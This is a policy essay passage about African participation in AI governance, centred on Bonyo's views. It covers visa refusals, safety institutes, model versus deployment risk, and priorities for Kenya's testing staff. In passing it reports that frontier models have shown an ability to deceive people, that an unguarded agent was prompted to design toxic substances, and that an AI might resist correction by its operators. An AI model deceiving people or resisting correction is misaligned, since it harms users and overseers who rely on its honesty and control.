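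Algorithmic vetting can mean software that ranks applicants by risk, checks their identity or selects files for an officer to examine closely. Her concern has some precedent. In 2020 Britain's Home Office dropped a tool that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged its use in court. At Bonyo's session, Elizabeth Tan of the UN refugee agency warned that an error by such tools can affect whether a person gets into a country or an asylum procedure, and that the person may not know how to challenge it.

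Bonyo named no government, system or case in her closing remarks, and the refusal figures don't show whether software affected the decisions. Nigeria's rate could be just as high if officers decided every case by hand. This uncertainty is the best argument for openness, because outsiders can't tell how much the software matters until governments disclose what they use. Governments may worry that applicants would learn to game a published scoring system, but they could still show the rules to independent auditors and publish error rates by nationality.

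The EU AI Act classes AI that helps officials examine visa applications as high-risk, but the public can't see the entries for these systems in the EU's register. The Act also doesn't bind Switzerland, so it wouldn't cover a Swiss consulate's decision on a visa for a delegate travelling to Geneva.

### Whether presence brings influence

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 suggests that visas explain only part of Africa's absence. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for the African technology policy group CIPESA, counts two African heads of state there, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Visa refusals don't explain why other heads of state stayed away. Only 11 African countries endorsed the final declaration. Nalwoga's list of Africa's difficulties includes a lack of money for regular attendance, incomplete policies and weak coordination, but not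 visas.

Nalwoga takes the low number of endorsements as a sign of poor consultation or an unsuitable agenda. Either is possible, but the governments that did not endorse include those that stayed away and perhaps some that attended and chose not to sign, which is itself a way of using influence. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), an account of a workshop with over 65 participants, credits India with including organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America in a way that earlier summits had not. The two accounts are compatible, because a summit can improve on its predecessors and still leave out most African governments.

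A sceptic could go further and say that seats matter little without technical staff, money or market power. The EU AI Act binds Nairobi companies because they want European customers, and more African delegates in Geneva wouldn't change that. AI executives sat with the G7 leaders in Évian because their companies build the models. The Geneva Dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary, so even a full African turnout would have had no binding rule to amend. Shumaila Hussaini Shahani of the Tech Global Institute told Bonyo's session that much of the world imports AI models and uses them in high-stakes settings without the means to evaluate them first. Delegates from countries that can't evaluate the models may have little evidence to present.

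Bonyo's experience in Geneva partly supports the sceptic. She chaired as well as attended, and Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office praised her "very compelling statement" on getting everybody to the table. Yet CADE's list of the main themes from the co-chairs' summary includes computing power, skills and children's rights, but not visas.

The best reply is that well-prepared participants often decide what the text says, even though market power determines which rules bind. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the whole Dialogue, though neither country has much market power in AI. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes an open call for co-chairs of individual sessions, a route that doesn't depend on a country's wealth. Expertise and attendance also build on each other. Researchers from AI4D, a programme on AI for development, presented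 new work across that week's events in Geneva, and people mostly learn how a standards committee works by sitting on one.

There is a good case against sending unprepared people to a single summit, but a weak one against paying for participation. A specialist who attends the same working group for three years, with colleagues at home collecting evidence, will probably have more influence than thirty delegates who come for one week in July. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop most consistently asked for travel money and help with visas, but they also wanted a formal role in setting agendas and an explanation of how their contributions affected decisions.

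Swiss officials at the workshop said that involving people from the Global South was a priority for Switzerland's 2027 AI summit. Switzerland will issue both the invitations and the visas, so it could process delegates' applications early and publish how many it refused. This would test Bonyo's argument far better than the 51% figure does.

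## Her views and the AI safety agenda

Bonyo's known statements on AI safety are brief. "Prioritize safety" is the third of four recommendations in the October 2024 article on women in African AI. In it, Botti-Lodovico reports that Bonyo favours an approach that "borrows from what the UK and US are already doing" through their AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Botti-Lodovico paraphrases the aim as adaptable regulation that aligns with other countries' rules. She also mentions, without attributing the observation to Bonyo, that Kenya had joined an international network of such institutes while most of Africa had not taken up the idea.

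Under the same heading, Bonyo speaks well of presidential directives, with President Biden's 2023 order on AI as the example. Her quoted words concern data about women, so they are weak evidence that she admired the order's provisions on testing models.

She evidently saw no conflict between sovereignty and safety. Seven months after telling the OECD panel "We have our own context", she was content to borrow from London and Washington. The 2024 Lawyers Hub report suggests how the two remarks probably fit together, with Africa taking a structure from abroad and deciding its contents for itself.

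### What became of the models she cited

The American examples have fared badly. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies may find a president's instruction easy to carry out, but the next president can easily cancel it. An African president's order on data about women would have the same weakness.

The US institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report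 informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear it will soften findings the technology industry dislikes. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

The British institute is faring better, though it has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) uses "safety" to cover any unintended harm, including large social and economic effects, and "security" mostly to mean protecting AI systems from attack and using them for cyber-defence. If the new name describes its work, the institute has moved away from the harms Bonyo talks about most.

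The network formally began three weeks after the article appeared. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists Kenya among its ten founders, which also include the United States, Japan and the European Commission. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network too dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. It met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists Kenya as a member.

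Kenya belongs to the network but has no institute of its own. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represented the country at the launch. Membership gives Kenya access to other countries' methods, but Kenya still needs people and computers to use them.

### Gaps in the record

Bonyo has no known developed view on catastrophic risk or on people losing control of advanced AI. Two items in her biography that might seem relevant are about other things.

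Bonyo spoke at the AI Fringe, a series of events in London around the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. She appeared on the first day, on a panel about how to stop AI from perpetuating privilege, while the second day was about defining AI safety, according to the programme in *AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023). *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023), a listener's account, records one point from her: she had managed to get into Britain, but what about the other 10,000 African lawyers who couldn't get visas? The organisers wanted to broaden the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so her invitation reveals little about what she thinks of frontier risks.

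She sits on a World Economic Forum council on autonomous systems, which the Forum's *Global Future Council on Autonomous Systems* describes as concerned with robots and other physical machines. The Forum has a separate council for artificial general intelligence, whose remit includes control and safety. She might share a complaint made in a Forum report on physical autonomy, probably her council's. Lokmat Times' *Next 5 years will shape robotics future* quotes the report's warning that "a few major actors" hold most of the data, computing power and supply chains. What she contributed to the report, if anything, is unknown.

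A recording of one of her talks may yet fill the gap.

### The case for testing at the source

People who put frontier safety first point out that a company trains a model once, usually in the United States or China, and then sells access over the internet, so customers in Lagos and Lyon can get the same abilities on the same day. If the model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the resulting epidemic won't stay in the country where it starts. Kenya can't retrain the model, so the best protection for Kenyans may be a test that the developer or a government carries out abroad before the model's release.

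The argument also rests on some harms, such as the spread of a virus, being much harder to undo than a loan decision, which a court can order a lender to reconsider. On this view, even a fairly small chance of such a disaster justifies a lot of work now, including in countries with more immediate problems.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its preliminary report, the newest international scientific assessment, at the Geneva dialogue in July 2026. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, summarises the report as finding that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of weak infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. Scientists at the dialogue also warned that frontier models had shown an ability to deceive people. If poor countries are least able to absorb a shock, they have a strong interest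 in seeing it prevented.

Africans make this case too. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a 2025 webinar at which Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI recounted prompting an AI agent without safety guardrails to design toxic substances. He urged governments to act before anyone misuses such a tool on a large scale, because they might not get a chance afterwards. Someone would still have to make the substances and get them to behave as predicted, but Akogo's demonstration makes it hard to treat biological misuse as a worry for rich countries only.

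The practical weakness is that government institutes mostly see unreleased models because companies agree to show them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. That is a little too strong, given the British institute's work, but a company could still stop cooperating with a government that has no law to compel it.

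### Orembo on model risk and deployment risk

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She bases her argument on a distinction between model risk, the danger from what a model itself can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make weapons, and deployment risk, the harm from how and where someone uses it. She accepts that model risks are legitimate concerns, but objects that international safety work measures them while mostly missing the harms Africans already face.

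She deliberately chooses ordinary examples. One is a credit-scoring system that quietly turns away informal workers, and another is a welfare system that makes automatic decisions nobody can appeal. In each case the model could pass every frontier safety test, because the fault lies in the surrounding rules and institutions. Orembo also cites the UN panel's finding that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, an error that could kill someone and that a test in English would never detect.

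She then explains that a borrowed safety rule can fail where the institutions it relies on are missing. A transparency report works in a country where journalists read it, regulators have the power to investigate and courts hear the resulting case. Without that scrutiny, a company can disclose a fault and carry on. Classifying systems by risk and asking firms for voluntary commitments depend on the same institutions.

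This part of the argument is persuasive, and the gap in Kenya's digital credit law supports it. Even a perfect expert audit of the banks' scoring software would have left most borrowers unprotected.

Orembo is less convincing when she calls such deployment risks "existential". Being shut out of credit can ruin a family, but the word normally refers to threats to humanity's survival or future. If the word covers both, it no longer helps a government distinguish harms it must prevent from those it can put right later. She also doesn't estimate how common the harms are, though she could fairly reply that the lack of measurement is her point.

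Her description of the safety institutes may also need updating. Singapore's institute has published advice for the network on testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, with data that represent their users. This comes close to what Orembo wants, although publishing advice is much easier than testing a clinic's chatbot in Dholuo.

### The African safety agenda

Segun and his 24 co-authors address both kinds of risk. They use the categories of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which separates malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, and give African examples, including ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned for trying to influence Ghana's presidential election, facial recognition in Uganda and the loss of call-centre work to chatbots. Rachel Adams, the second author, is the consultant Bonyo praised for her part in the African Union's AI strategy. Segun and his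 co-authors welcome that strategy but criticise its limited coverage of technical safety measures.

The paper's definition of safety includes existential risks, but its coverage of frontier risk is thinner than that suggests. The passage on "loss of control" is mainly about armed groups, mercenaries and military drones. It doesn't examine whether an AI system might act against its operators' wishes and resist correction.

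According to the paper, only 26.8% of the African states measured showed concrete activity on AI safety. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which assessed 41 African countries and found evidence of work on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in 11 of them. A country counted if there was evidence from government frameworks, government actions or organisations outside government. Only Kenya had evidence from all three.

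This standard was easy to meet. Part of Kenya's evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI plan, and in another country the work of a university or charity could have been enough. The figure therefore probably overstates what governments had done. But the researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union's strategy, Kenya's entry into the network and South Africa's 2024 policy framework. A new count might well find more than 11 countries, though it would be little evidence of whether any of them can test a model.

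The paper proposes five things:

- AI policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first;
- an African AI safety institute to test models, study risks and advise governments;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

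The language tests are the most practical of these. Developers could use them anywhere, and a poor result in Hausa or Amharic would be hard for a company to dismiss. Africa has perhaps 2,000 languages, so 25 is a modest start. The paper also raises the concern that AI firms will favour the commercially attractive ones.

The early warning system needs more caution. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio for inflammatory stories and alert the authorities and others. Yet the same paper warns that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, and it cites the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts. A government could use a tool that finds dangerous rumours in Oromo to identify critics who use that language. The paper calls for human rights to guide all AI policy, but it doesn't specify who would control the alerts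 or who could challenge them.

### Where Bonyo fits

Bonyo's views seem closest to those of Segun and colleagues, though this is an inference from a few sentences. Like them, she wants Africa to learn from the safety institutes, and most of the harms she has described, such as deepfakes of women in politics, come from how people use AI. She also called for a gender approach to AI "in terms of deployment, safety, and governance". She may use "safety" more narrowly than the paper does, since she lists it separately from deployment, but the wording of a list is weak evidence.

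Bonyo is also closer to Orembo than her advice to borrow from Britain and America suggests. Orembo wants a safety institute too, run through the African Union, and objects mainly to copying instruments that depend on conditions Africa lacks. Nothing indicates how Bonyo would rank a small risk of an engineered epidemic against a large number of unfair loans, the question that would really separate her from one camp or the other.

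### What should count as safety

The dispute over the word "safety" is partly about money and attention, because work that counts as AI safety gets summits and institutes. Brookings (2025) introduced a project on the subject by arguing that safety narratives often favour Western perspectives and technical risk over wider harm to society. Scott Timcke, a co-author of the African agenda, said at the webinar, "AI safety without justice is just safety for some."

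But a very broad definition has drawbacks too. The African agenda includes electronic waste in Accra and data centres' water use. These are real problems, but an institute responsible for all of them would duplicate the work of several ministries and might do none of it well.

It may be more useful to ask who can fix a particular fault. Only the developer can make a model refuse to help with a nerve agent, at least while it controls access to the model. Only a lender, or a regulator with power over the lender, can give a rejected borrower an appeal. Both the developer and the hospital can act on the mistranslated antibiotics, since the developer could improve the model and the hospital could refuse to use it until someone has tested it. Orembo's two categories overlap more than she allows, and an African institute could usefully start with the problems that fall in both.

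### Where scarce staff should go

If Kenya could hire ten people able to test AI systems, it could ask them to check whether frontier models could help someone make biological weapons, as the British institute does on a budget of around $80 million, by ABC News's comparison. Kenya's testers would have less access to the models than the British institute and far less computing power, since Segun and colleagues put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%. Even an alarming result might change little, because Kenya can't stop a Californian company from releasing a model.

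The same ten people could instead test a medical chatbot in Swahili before the health ministry buys it. Their result could stop the purchase, and probably nobody else would do the work. In its contribution to the network, France's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

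So most of the staff should work on deployment. The best argument against assigning all ten to it is that the US centre has stopped publishing, and a country that relies entirely on foreign tests can lose them without warning. One or two specialists could follow the evidence on frontier AI and use Kenya's place in the network to ask for test results. Severe risks also require local preparation that a London laboratory cannot provide. Segun and colleagues point out that AI coding tools can help attackers break into poorly defended government websites, which only the governments concerned can repair.

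### What to borrow

Bonyo's advice to borrow from the UK and US is sounder for methods than for institutions. The network's new guidance covers topics such as choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and keeping proper logs, which would be as useful in Kampala as in London. The American institute's legal position shows why an African version would need a duty to publish in its founding law and a director whom a politician couldn't easily dismiss.

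Orembo's proposal to run an institute through the African Union makes sense as a way to share expertise, because few of the 54 countries could afford a good one alone. But the institute would have no power to take a product off the market. If it found that a credit-scoring system rejected women unfairly, a national regulator would still have to act, and many regulators are short of money. The institute might be worth building anyway, because regulators could act on its published tests or be asked to explain why they hadn't.

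Testing could also begin without the companies' permission. Developers have to cooperate for a model to be tested before release, but anyone with an ordinary account can ask a released chatbot 500 medical questions in Wolof and publish its wrong answers.
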